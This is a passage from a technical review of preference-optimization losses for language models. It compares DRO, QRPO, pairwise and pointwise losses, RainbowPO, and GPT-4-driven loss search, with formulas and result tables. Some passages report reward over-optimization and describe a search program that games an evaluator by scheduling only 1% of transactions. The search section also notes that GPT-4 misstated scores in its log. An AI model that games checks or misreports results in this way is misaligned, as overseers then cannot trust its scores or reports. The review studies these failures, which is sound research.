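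Fresh responses mattered more, adding about 8 points for both model sizes with the KL distance. This gain depended on access to the true judge. When the team first trained a reward model on the preference pairs and then optimized against it, the results were far worse than offline DPO's. The learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell, which is over-optimization again. Repeating the process in rounds also helped, raising the 70B model's win rate on AlpacaEval prompts from 85.5% after one online round to 93.8% after three. The 8B figures come from three runs each, but the 70B figures come from single runs, so differences of a point or two between 70B figures mean little.

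These results conflict with Gao and colleagues' comparison on shared pairs. With two stored responses, the squared RPO loss is the same as REBEL's, and it trailed DPO by 7 points at 8B and nearly 10 at 70B. Matrenok and colleagues, who gave each method the same tuning budget, also found that REBEL did no better than DPO in most comparisons on stored or pre-generated data. The evidence for squared regression on reward differences therefore comes mainly from experiments with fresh data. One possible reason is that pairs with very large reward differences can dominate training under a squared loss.

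### Learning from single responses

Regression on differences needs two responses to each prompt. Many records contain only one, such as a chatbot's answer and the user's thumbs-up. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, keep the normalizing constant in the loss and learn it. Their method, direct reward optimization (DRO), minimizes

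$$\frac{1}{2}\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^2$$

over both the policy and $V$. At the optimum, $V(x) = \beta\log Z(x)$, which is larger than the average reward that AWR uses. If the data cover every response that the reference can produce, the optimum is unique, and the two networks can learn separately without any explicit link between them.

For three equally likely responses with rewards 1, 0 and −1 and $\beta = 1$, the correct $V$ is 0.31, so the targets for the log-ratios are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. The resulting policy is the one in the first row of the earlier table, but unlike AWR, DRO reaches it by pushing the two worse responses down. DRO stops pushing once they reach their targets, whereas DPO's loss on a single labelled pair never stops.

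In standard policy gradient methods, subtracting a baseline from the reward only reduces noise. Richemond and colleagues point out that $V$ matters more here, because the average of $V(x)\nabla\log\pi$ is zero only for responses drawn from the current policy. On stored data, an error in $V$ changes the direction of the average update. If $V$ is too low, all the targets are too high, and training raises the probability of the stored responses as a group.

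Richemond and colleagues trained T5 models with DRO on UltraFeedback and had PaLM 2 compare them with models trained by KTO, which treats the normalizing constant as the same for every prompt in a batch. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 57.5% at 3 billion. But DRO learned from numerical scores, while KTO received only a good or bad label based on whether the score was above the batch average. Comparing versions of DRO isolates the effect of $V$ better. Using one value for the whole batch lowered DRO's win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 72.1%, and making the policy and $V$ share a network lowered it to 55.5%.

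Another option is to replace $\beta\log Z(x)$ with the average reward, which is much easier to estimate from a few samples. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies this substitution in a method that trains in rounds. The average reward can never exceed $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the targets are too high to be the log-ratios of a real distribution. For the three responses with $\beta = 0.5$, minimizing the squared loss gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04, while the exact solution gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The approximation keeps the policy closer to its reference.

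### A normalizing constant in closed form

Matrenok and colleagues change the reward so that the constant can be computed. They first show that estimating it directly is infeasible for typical rewards. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta = 0.1$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference's responses depends mostly on responses with rewards about ten standard deviations above the mean, which practically never occur in a sample. A reasonable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

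Their method, QRPO, replaces each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or reward model. The constant is then

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

The loss is DRO's with the quantile as the reward and a known number in place of $V$. For $\beta = 0.1$ that number is 0.77, so a response at the 77th percentile should keep its reference probability. A median response should fall to about 7% of its reference probability, and the best should become ten times as probable. In general, a response's probability can increase by a factor of at most about $1/\beta$. The optimal policy roughly matches sampling $1/\beta + 1$ responses from the reference and keeping the best.

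If two responses fall at the 95th and 90th percentiles, their target log-ratios are 1.8 and 1.3, so QRPO makes both more probable. DPO, which uses a pairwise loss, would treat the second as the rejected response and make it less probable. However, quantiles keep only the ranking, so a response slightly better than everything the reference produces gets the same reward as one that is vastly better. Matrenok and colleagues allow a further function of the quantile to restore some of the reward distribution's shape, since the integral stays computable. The only alternative they report trying, the logarithm, did slightly worse.

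They trained 225 models for each method. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and, in the last row, pass rates on LeetCode.

| Model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
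| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

QRPO was best or tied for best in every row, though its lead over the runner-up was often small. Richer reward information is unlikely to explain the Magpie-Air results, because Matrenok and colleagues estimated each quantile there from a single reference response. Each estimate could only be 0 or 1, which is as coarse as a preference label. The remaining difference from DPO was QRPO's fixed target for each response. More reference samples did help when the training responses came from the reference model itself.

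The reward model in these experiments, ArmoRM, was trained not to favour long answers. DPO and SimPO were trained only on preferences derived from its scores, and on Magpie-Air their implicit rewards still rose with length. QRPO and REBEL showed this trend much less. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that converting scores to preferences reintroduces the length bias. On UltraFeedback, however, the Llama model trained with QRPO had a raw win rate of 65.6%, far above its length-controlled win rate of 49.8%. A higher raw win rate usually indicates long answers, so training on numerical rewards does not reliably prevent them.

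## Sorting variants by score and by type of comparison

QRPO gives each response its own target, while DPO and REBEL constrain only the difference between two responses. Designers face the same choice when the data contain nothing but preference labels. Gorbatovski and colleagues, whose study came out in 2025 and appeared at ICML 2026, sort eight methods by this choice and by the score:

| Score | Pairwise | Pointwise |
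|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | DPO, IPO, SimPO | NCA, Cal-DPO, APO-Zero |
| Log-odds | ORPO | ASFT |

SimPO is in the first row because the paper treats it as having a uniform reference policy. The paper concludes that the trained model's quality depends largely on the type of comparison and much less on the score.

### The pointwise losses

A pairwise loss can fall while both responses become less probable. Most pointwise losses began as attempts to prevent this.

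*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives NCA from the task of deciding whether a single response came from the optimal policy or the reference. One term in the loss raises the likelihood of the chosen response and another, with half the weight, lowers it, so the response's scaled log-ratio settles at $\log 2$. The loss only lowers the likelihood of the rejected response.

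*Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adds two squared-error terms to a DPO loss, with targets of $1/(2\beta)$ for the chosen log-ratio and $-1/(2\beta)$ for the rejected one.

*ASFT* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses separate loss terms to raise the log-odds of the chosen response and lower those of the rejected one.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that a preference label does not show whether the chosen response is any good. If a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10 and the chosen responses are worth 8, making the chosen responses more probable harms the model. About 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. APO-Zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. A related loss, APO-Down, lowers both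 and is meant for models that are already better than the chosen responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested only APO-Zero.

In the table, $L$ is a log-ratio and $o$ is the log-odds. Each loss is shown for the example pair, where $L_w = 2$ and $L_l = -1$, and again after both log-ratios fall by 3. DPO's loss is 0.554 in both cases.

| Method | Loss, with $\beta = 0.1$ where it applies | Example | Both 3 lower |
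|---|---|---|---|
| NCA | $-\log\sigma(\beta L_w) - \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\beta L_w) - \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\beta L_l)$ | 1.319 | 1.323 |
| Cal-DPO | $-\log\sigma(L_w - L_l) + \big(L_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2 + \big(L_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | 25.05 | 37.05 |
| APO-Zero | $-\sigma(\beta L_w) + \sigma(\beta L_l)$ | −0.075 | −0.074 |
| ASFT | $-\log\sigma(o_w) - \log\sigma(-o_l)$ | 1.118 | 1.143 |

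All four losses rise, but NCA and APO-Zero hardly change. How strongly a pointwise loss penalizes a joint fall depends on both $\beta$ and the loss's form.

Cal-DPO is really a hybrid, since its first term is DPO's loss with $\beta = 1$. Its squared terms also contain a pairwise part:

$$\Big(L_w - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(L_l + \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\rho - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\Big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L_w + L_l\big)^2$$

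The first term on the right is a squared loss on the margin, like IPO's. Only the last term is pointwise, and it pulls the pair's average log-ratio towards zero.

### The link between ORPO and ASFT

ORPO and ASFT both start from $p$, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. Applying $\sigma$ to the log-odds of $p$ gives back $p$, so ASFT's preference term simplifies to

$$-\log p_w - \log(1 - p_l)$$

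This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier that should answer "yes" to the chosen response and "no" to the rejected one. Substituting $p$ into ORPO's preference term gives the same expression plus a correction:

$$-\log p_w - \log(1-p_l) + \log\big[p_w(1-p_l) + p_l(1-p_w)\big]$$

If two independent coins land heads with probabilities $p_w$ and $p_l$, ASFT's loss is the negative log-probability that the first lands heads and the second tails. ORPO's loss is the negative log-probability of the same outcome, given that exactly one coin lands heads. It equals ASFT's loss plus the log of the probability that exactly one coin lands heads. That log is never positive, so ORPO's loss never exceeds ASFT's. On the example pair, ORPO's loss is 0.378 and ASFT's is 1.118.

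Gorbatovski and colleagues infer that minimizing ASFT's loss automatically minimizes ORPO's, which is true only at the ideal end point, where $p_w = 1$ and $p_l = 0$. Before that point, ASFT's loss can fall while ORPO's rises. For example, if $p_w$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and $p_l$ from 0.05 to 0.2, ASFT's loss falls from 2.35 to 1.43, but ORPO's rises from 0.39 to 0.46.

The algebra also bears on the supervised term that both methods add. With a weight of $\lambda$ on the preference term, the full ASFT loss is

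$$-(1+\lambda)\log p_w - \lambda\log(1-p_l)$$

The supervised term therefore adds nothing new to ASFT and only shifts the balance towards the chosen response. This argument is weaker for ORPO. Its preference term also contains $-\log p_w$, but the correction partly offsets it, and the whole term depends only on the ratio of the two odds. Doubling both odds therefore leaves the preference term unchanged but would lower a supervised term. Experiments are needed to determine whether ORPO can do without the supervised term.

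Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with and without the supervised term, starting from either the base model or a version they had already fine-tuned on the chosen responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Supervised term | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Yes | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuned | Yes | 13.4% | 11.4% |
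| Fine-tuned | No | 24.1% | 16.4% |

Fine-tuning alone reached 6.7%, and DPO after fine-tuning reached 23.4%. Moving the supervised training into its own stage thus brought ORPO level with DPO. The second row shows that the separate stage helped only when the supervised term was removed from the preference loss. A heavier preference term might have narrowed the gap, because the best $\lambda$ was 1, the largest of the four values tried. Hong and colleagues had used values from 0.1 to 0.25 for their main ORPO models.

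### What β does without a reference

The original ORPO and ASFT losses have no $\beta$. To compare them with the other methods, Gorbatovski and colleagues multiply the log-odds by a $\beta$. This changes how quickly the gradient weights shrink, but it does not penalize divergence, since neither loss has a reference policy.

Tuning $\beta$ instead of fixing it at 1 raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. On Reddit summaries (TL;DR), the win rate rose by 7 points for ORPO and 43 for ASFT.

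A Taylor expansion suggests why ASFT gained so much more. For small $\beta$,

$$-\log\sigma(\beta o_w) - \log\sigma(-\beta o_l) \approx 2\log 2 - \tfrac{\beta}{2}(o_w - o_l)$$

ORPO's loss has the same expansion with $\log 2$ as the constant, so a small $\beta$ makes ASFT nearly a pairwise loss. On the example pair, ASFT in its original form gives the rejected response 37% as much weight as the chosen one. This rises to 71% with $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 76% for ORPO at any $\beta$. The best $\beta$ for ASFT on the summaries was 0.001, where ASFT and ORPO are almost the same. This supports the view that pairwise comparison helps, but it also means that "pointwise" describes the tuned loss less accurately than its formula suggests.

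### The tuned comparison

For the main experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations. They then applied each preference loss to 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, tuning both $\beta$ and the learning rate for most methods. They also trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, where answers can be checked without a judge model. The experiments together took about 651 GPU-days.

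The methods differed little on summarization. With the 3B model and 500 test posts, GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to the reference one between 90.2% and 92.6% of the time for seven of the eight methods, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. ASFT scored lower, at 87.2%, and APO-Zero, a pointwise method, scored highest.

Other comparisons showed larger gaps. In the table, the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, and the mathematics figures are average success rates across six benchmarks.

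| Method | Llama 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 7B, maths | Qwen 14B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.4% | 26.8% | 19.0% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 11.2% | 28.2% | 19.1% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 10.6% | 27.7% | 21.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 10.7% | 28.3% | 20.9% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | 10.4% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| NCA | 10.3% | 23.2% | 15.1% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
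| Cal-DPO | 10.6% | 23.2% | 15.2% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | 10.6% | 20.8% | 13.5% | 29.0% | 30.8% |

With Llama 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. The average gap was 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. Every pairwise method also beat every pointwise one with Mistral 7B and, on the mathematics average, with Qwen 14B. With Llama 3B and Qwen 7B, the two groups' scores overlapped.

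To test the Llama results, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the actual grouping with all 70 ways of dividing eight methods into two groups of four. At 8B, the actual grouping gave the largest gap on all four measures (both AlpacaEval win rates, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench), so $p = 1/70 \approx 0.014$ for each, the smallest value the test can produce. At 3B, it gave the largest gap on only two of the four, and $p$ was 0.44 on MT-Bench. The four 8B results are not independent, because they all come from the same eight models.

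The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods does not depend on a single lucky setting. When Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's best three settings at 8B, the pairwise methods scored between 25.7% and 27.1% and the pointwise ones between 20.3% and 22.8%. But some methods did best at the edge of the range of learning rates tried. At 8B, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero did best with the lowest rate, so an even lower one might have helped them, while DPO and IPO did best with the highest.

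These results contradict several papers that introduced the pointwise methods. Chen and colleagues reported that NCA beats DPO on mathematics and coding, but Gorbatovski and colleagues, using mathematics data from the same source, found DPO ahead by 1.6 points at 7B and 2.0 at 14B. Wang and colleagues reported that ASFT clearly outperforms DPO and its variants on Arena-Hard, but in the newer comparison it came last on that benchmark at 8B. Wang and colleagues also argued that Bradley–Terry losses lower the probability of the rejected response faster than they raise that of the chosen one. This is true of derivatives with respect to the probabilities themselves, but a network's updates act through log-probabilities, and DPO gives the log-probabilities of the two responses equal weight.

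### How much the score matters

There is less evidence about scores than about comparisons because only ORPO and ASFT use the log-odds. At 8B, ORPO, which is pairwise, has the highest AlpacaEval result, and ASFT, which is pointwise, has the lowest. This could mean that the log-odds suit pairwise losses but not pointwise ones, or equally that they neither help nor hurt, as the average of the two results suggests.

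Two further experiments are cleaner because each keeps the score constant and changes only the type of comparison. One uses AlphaPO's power-based score, and the other uses f-DPO's forward KL score.

| Score | Qwen 7B, pairwise | Qwen 7B, pointwise | Qwen 14B, pairwise | Qwen 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaPO | 29.5% | 29.2% | 31.6% | 29.2% |
| Forward KL | 26.7% | 26.4% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

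The pairwise version won each time, though at 7B the differences are about the size of the variation between random seeds. However, the table supports the claim that the score is secondary only when comparing log-ratios with log-odds. At 14B, replacing DPO's log-ratio with the forward KL score lowers the result of a pairwise loss by 4.4 points, almost twice the largest effect of switching to a pointwise comparison.

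The judged benchmarks also depend on the language models that score them, mostly from the GPT family. One judge's bias is unlikely to explain the gap at larger sizes, given the mathematics results and the MT-Bench results, where Kimi K2.5 was the judge. All the preference data were collected before training, so the ranking may not hold for methods that generate new responses during training.

### Prompt bias

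Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap by what each type of loss does to the average score of a prompt's responses, which they call the prompt bias. Let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be the two scores. A pairwise loss has the form $f(S_w - S_l)$, so

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial S_w} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial S_l} = f'(S_w - S_l) - f'(S_w - S_l) = 0$$

The sum measures how the loss changes when both scores rise by the same small amount. It is zero for every pair, and so also for any set of pairs that share a prompt. A pairwise loss therefore gives the model no direct reason to move a prompt's scores up or down together. For a pointwise loss $g(S_w) + h(S_l)$, the sum is $g'(S_w) + h'(S_l)$, which is usually not zero. In ASFT it is

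$$\sigma(S_w) - 1 + \sigma(S_l)$$

On the example pair this is −0.28, so raising both scores together would lower the loss.

The hypothesis is that shifting these averages uses up some of the model's capacity, leaving less for pairs that are hard to rank. The two types of loss should then perform alike when a task is easy enough for the model to do both jobs or too hard for it to do either, and differ most at intermediate difficulty. This would fit the near-ties on summaries, the wide gap for Llama 8B and the mixed results for Llama 3B. But Gorbatovski and colleagues had no separate measure of difficulty, so it is hard to use these results to refute a hypothesis that allows ties on both easy and very hard tasks.

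They tested the mechanism in a small simulation. Each of 2,000 examples had a prompt, represented by a number between 0 and 1, and two responses, each with a numerical quality. In the biased condition, they added 0.9 to both qualities whenever the prompt was below 0.5. A tiny network received the prompt and one response's quality and learned to output a score. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

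Without the added bias, all losses ranked the responses equally well. When bias was added, the pointwise losses removed more of it from the learned scores, but they could be less accurate than the other losses. This accuracy gap was clearest when the network had three hidden units. The results overlapped with one unit, and the gap disappeared with more than four.

The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, but its design favours pairwise losses. The bias never changes which response is better, so a network can satisfy a pairwise loss by scoring better responses higher. A pointwise loss pushes the scores of chosen responses above zero and those of rejected responses below zero, so the network must also learn where the bias begins.

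In a second test, Gorbatovski and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the trained language models' scores lay between prompts rather than between the two responses to one prompt. At 8B, the between-prompt share was larger after pairwise training, as the hypothesis predicts. At 3B, the results were mixed. This is the most direct evidence for the first half of the explanation, that pointwise losses reduce prompt bias, but it does not show that reducing the bias made the models worse.

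The shift also may not take much effort at the tuned settings. All log-ratios start at zero, where the two derivatives sum to zero for NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero. The best $\beta$ for NCA at 8B was 0.0003. With that value, the upward push on the chosen response would exceed the downward push on the rejected one by only 6%, even if both log-ratios had fallen to −100. The simulation used $\beta = 1$, so it tested pointwise losses under very different conditions.

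Gradient weights are another possible explanation. At its best setting for the 8B model, $\beta = 0.003$, DPO's weight (leaving out the factor $\beta$) falls from 0.5 to 0.29 as the margin grows from 0 to 300. With log-ratios of 100 and −200, which give the same margin, NCA's weights fall by less than 5%, so NCA keeps updating on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Gorbatovski and colleagues mention such wasted updates in their own explanation, but the waste would occur even without prompt bias. Adding Cal-DPO's term $\frac{1}{2}(L_w + L_l)^2$ to DPO, with everything else fixed, would help separate the two explanations.

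### RainbowPO: adding one component at a time

Zhao and colleagues divide the variants more finely in *RainbowPO*, using seven components: length normalization, the loss shape, the target margin, the reference policy, contextual scaling, rejection sampling and the supervised term. The paper takes its name and approach from Rainbow, a 2018 study that combined improvements to a reinforcement learning algorithm.

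Two of these need explaining. Rejection sampling selects the training responses so that their distribution is closer to the optimal policy's. The new proposal for the reference policy is to mix the usual reference with an imaginary one that separates every chosen response from its rejected partner by a fixed amount. With $a$ for the average log-probability per token, the logistic loss then acts on

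$$\beta(a_w - a_l) - \alpha\beta\big(a_w^{\text{ref}} - a_l^{\text{ref}}\big) - (1-\alpha)\gamma$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is SimPO, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is DPO with length normalization. On the example pair with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the value is 0.50 for SimPO, 0.15 for length-normalized DPO and 0.32 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Like SimPO's prior in the framework of Tutunov and colleagues, the imaginary policy depends on which response the judge chose, so the mixture is best understood as an adjustable offset.

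Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts. Each pair contained the best and worst of five responses, as scored by a reward model. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B each judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the change in percentage points from adding one component to DPO or length-normalized DPO. "LC" is the length-controlled win rate under GPT-4 Turbo, and "mean" averages the raw and length-controlled win rates from both judges.

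| Component | DPO, LC | DPO, mean | Normalized DPO, LC | Normalized DPO, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +2.39 | +1.76 | – | – |
| Mixed reference | −1.70 | +0.04 | +3.18 | +1.59 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.74 | +0.16 | +1.65 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.99 | +0.09 | −1.05 | −0.93 |
| Target margin | −0.18 | −0.74 | −1.50 | −0.51 |
| Squared loss | −2.35 | −1.71 | – | – |
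| Supervised term | – | – | −4.37 | −2.26 |

The paper gives −1.21 as the mean for the squared loss, but the four values average −1.71. Each length-controlled win rate here has a standard error of about 0.75 points, so the difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Only length normalization clearly helped by itself. The mixed reference did not help plain DPO but did help once normalization was added, and rejection sampling went from slightly helpful to slightly harmful.

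RainbowPO combines the three components that helped. Zhao and colleagues added them one after another, tuning the new settings at each step. They also changed the warm-up, the early phase of training in which the learning rate rises.

| Added step | LC, GPT-4 Turbo | LC, Llama-3-70B | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.9% | 57.8% | 2,169 |
| Length normalization | 44.3% | 61.4% | 1,942 |
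| Mixed reference | 47.5% | 61.9% | 1,890 |
| Different warm-up | 48.5% | 63.4% | 1,919 |
| Contextual scaling | 51.7% | 63.9% | 1,878 |

The total gain is nearly 10 points under one judge and 6 under the other. Its source also depends on the judge. Under Llama-3-70B, length normalization accounts for more than half of the gain, and the mixed reference and contextual scaling add about half a point each. Removing the mixed reference from the final method raised the length-controlled figure to 64.6% under Llama but lowered it to 50.5% under GPT-4, although Zhao and colleagues say that every component is necessary.

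Part of the improvement may also come from tuning. When Zhao and colleagues tuned DPO further, it reached 43.7% as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, within one percentage point of the result with length normalization. After one pass through the data, RainbowPO scored 48.1% and SimPO 48.0%. RainbowPO's advantage appeared only after three passes.

### Where the two taxonomies agree and conflict

Both studies find that a supervised term harms the preference stage, which explains why they disagree about ORPO. In the one-pass comparison by Zhao and colleagues, ORPO scored 22.9%, the same as the model before preference training, and came last of seven methods, while Gorbatovski and colleagues found it among the best. Zhao and colleagues used the original version, which has a supervised term and no tunable $\beta$ inside the log-odds.

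The two studies disagree slightly about the squared loss. IPO scored 2.4 points below DPO in one and 1.4 points above it in the other, which fits GPO's finding that different loss shapes reach similar peak performance.

Length normalization is the most important component in *RainbowPO*, but Gorbatovski and colleagues treat it as a detail of the score. In their tests with 8B models, the two pairwise methods that normalize, SimPO and ORPO, averaged 28.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.5% for DPO and IPO, which do not. The gap was wider on Arena-Hard, at 21.2% to 19.1%. ASFT also normalizes, but it did worst on both benchmarks. Any benefit of normalization therefore seems to depend on the rest of the loss and on the benchmark.

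*RainbowPO* cannot show whether pairwise comparison is important, because its taxonomy includes only pairwise methods. Its experiments do include KTO, which has separate terms for good and bad responses. KTO scored 35.6% after one pass, compared with 38.0% for DPO, and it also scored lower than DPO in the RPO ablations.

Neither taxonomy accounts for the relation between the model and its training data, the relation that motivated APO. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained base models on other models' responses, while Zhao and colleagues trained a finished chat model on its own responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same prompts, and a version of APO outperformed DPO on each. They chose between APO-Zero and APO-Down according to the model and the data, so their result does not directly contradict the poor performance of APO-Zero alone.

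## Automatic search for new preference losses

Since 2024, several teams have used search programs to design losses. The program proposes a loss, trains a model with it, and uses the model's score to decide what to try next. The best-known of these searches returned a loss that the theories rule out.

### GPT-4 as the designer

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write losses as short Python functions. Each function receives the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and the reference, and returns a loss. The prompt fixes $\beta$ at 0.05 and lists four existing losses with their scores: DPO, the hinge, IPO and a paired version of KTO. The search then repeats four steps:

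1. GPT-4 writes down its reasoning, a name for the new loss, and the code.
2. Unit tests run the code. If it fails, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again.
3. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, already fine-tuned on conversations, makes two passes through about 7,000 preference pairs with the new loss. All other settings stay at the values used for DPO. A run takes about half an hour on eight A100 GPUs.
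4. The trained model answers the 80 multi-turn questions of MT-Bench. GPT-4, now acting as judge, grades the answers out of 10, and the average score goes back into the prompt.

The team evaluated about 100 losses. In one published log, GPT-4 first subtracted 0.1 from DPO's margin (which scored 7.71), then tried a variable margin (7.52), then added the hinge loss to the logistic loss (7.74), and then reweighted the sum (7.86). GPT-4 wrongly wrote that the first loss had beaten the hinge loss and IPO, which had scored 7.88 and 7.84, and that the third had slightly beaten DPO, which had scored 7.89.

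The evidence that feedback helps comes from a smaller test on image classification, where GPT-4 found worse losses and did not refine its ideas when the prompt contained no scores.

### Scores in the search and afterwards

Six of the seven best losses combine the logistic loss with the exponential or hinge loss. The table compares their search scores with results on two other tasks. The AlpacaEval 2 columns give raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates against GPT-4, and the last column gives win rates against human-preferred Reddit summaries.

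| Loss | Form | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, LC | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic | 7.888 | 11.2% | 12.8% | 88.3% |
| DPO, public model | Logistic | 7.810 | 12.0% | 14.7% | – |
| SLiC | Hinge | 7.881 | 10.7% | 13.2% | 83.0% |
| DBAQL | Logistic and exponential, weighted by batch variance | 7.978 | 10.7% | 11.4% | 84.7% |
| AQL | Logistic and hinge, sigmoid weight | 7.953 | 11.1% | 13.6% | 81.9% |
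| PADLL | Logistic, halved for negative margins | 7.941 | 14.1% | 14.9% | 88.5% |
| AQFL | Logistic and hinge, weighted by distance from a typical margin | 7.931 | 13.6% | 15.6% | 85.0% |
| CELL | Logistic and exponential, half each | 7.925 | 10.3% | 12.3% | 86.3% |
| DiscoPOP | Logistic and exponential, sigmoid weight | 7.916 | 13.2% | 14.8% | 87.6% |
| PFL | Logistic or hinge, depending on the policy's ranking | 7.900 | 8.2% | 10.7% | 79.8% |

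DBAQL, the top scorer in the search, did worse than every baseline on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Across the seven discovered losses, the rank correlation between MT-Bench and length-controlled AlpacaEval scores was only 0.14.

DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven losses in the search. Lu and colleagues chose it because it did consistently well on the other tasks and had unusual properties, so its results on those tasks are no longer an independent test. DiscoPOP's length-controlled win rate is 2 points higher than that of the team's own DPO run, but almost the same as that of the public DPO model, which was trained with the same recipe. On summarization, DPO, PADLL and DiscoPOP are within about one point of each other, which is roughly the standard error of a single result.

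In a third task, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews. With $\beta$ between 0.025 and 0.1, DiscoPOP achieved a better combination of reward and KL divergence than DPO.

### Picking the best of 100 noisy scores

The published log happens to show how noisy the scores are. GPT-4's first proposal subtracts 0.1 from the margin, but the code then multiplies the result by $\beta = 0.05$, so the scaled margin shifts by only 0.005. At the start of training, the gradient weight is 0.501 instead of 0.500. This loss is practically identical to DPO, yet it scored 0.18 lower, a larger gap than the 0.09 by which the best loss in the search beat DPO.

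With the public model included, essentially the same loss has scored 7.888, 7.810 and 7.709. The standard deviation of these scores is about 0.09, though three values give only a rough estimate. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. So if all 100 losses had been exactly as good as DPO, the expected top score would have been about 8.03, higher than any score the search found.

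The code for the winning loss, DBAQL, supports this reading. It weights the logistic loss by $\sigma(\mathrm{Var}[\rho])$, with the variance taken over the batch, and the exponential loss by one minus that weight. When the variance exceeds 5, the logistic loss has more than 99% of the weight. The logistic part also divides the scaled margin by 0.9, so at those variances DBAQL is nearly DPO with $\beta = 0.056$. The code computes the "adaptive quantile" that DBAQL is named after, but the loss doesn't use it.

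Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured how such luck affects comparisons between search methods. They tested three methods that use a language model to repeatedly improve a program, on five optimization tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 steps each. On a task about the cost of broadcasting data, the method with the worst average result also had the best single run of any method.

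Keeping the highest score also rewards programs that exploit scoring errors. On a scheduling task, one method's best program scored more than four times as high as any earlier result because it scheduled only one of every 100 transactions and the evaluator didn't check for the rest. Only two of that method's 40 runs found the exploit, so a single run would probably have missed it. A preference-loss search that relies on a judge model can similarly select for whatever the judge overrates.

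### A loss that rises through zero

DiscoPOP blends the logistic and exponential losses, with a weight that depends on the scaled margin:

$$f(v) = \big(1-\sigma(v/\tau)\big)\log(1+e^{-v}) + \sigma(v/\tau)\,e^{-v}, \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

| $v$ | Weight on exponential | Logistic | Exponential | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.119 | 0.744 | 1.105 | 0.787 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.847 |
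| 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.644 | 0.905 | 0.874 |

Both parts fall as $v$ grows, but the blend rises because the weight moves quickly from the smaller loss to the larger one. At $v = 0$, the falling parts contribute −0.75 to the slope and the moving weight contributes +1.53, for a total of +0.78. This positive slope violates both GPO's slope condition and Zhou and colleagues' requirement that a loss always decrease.

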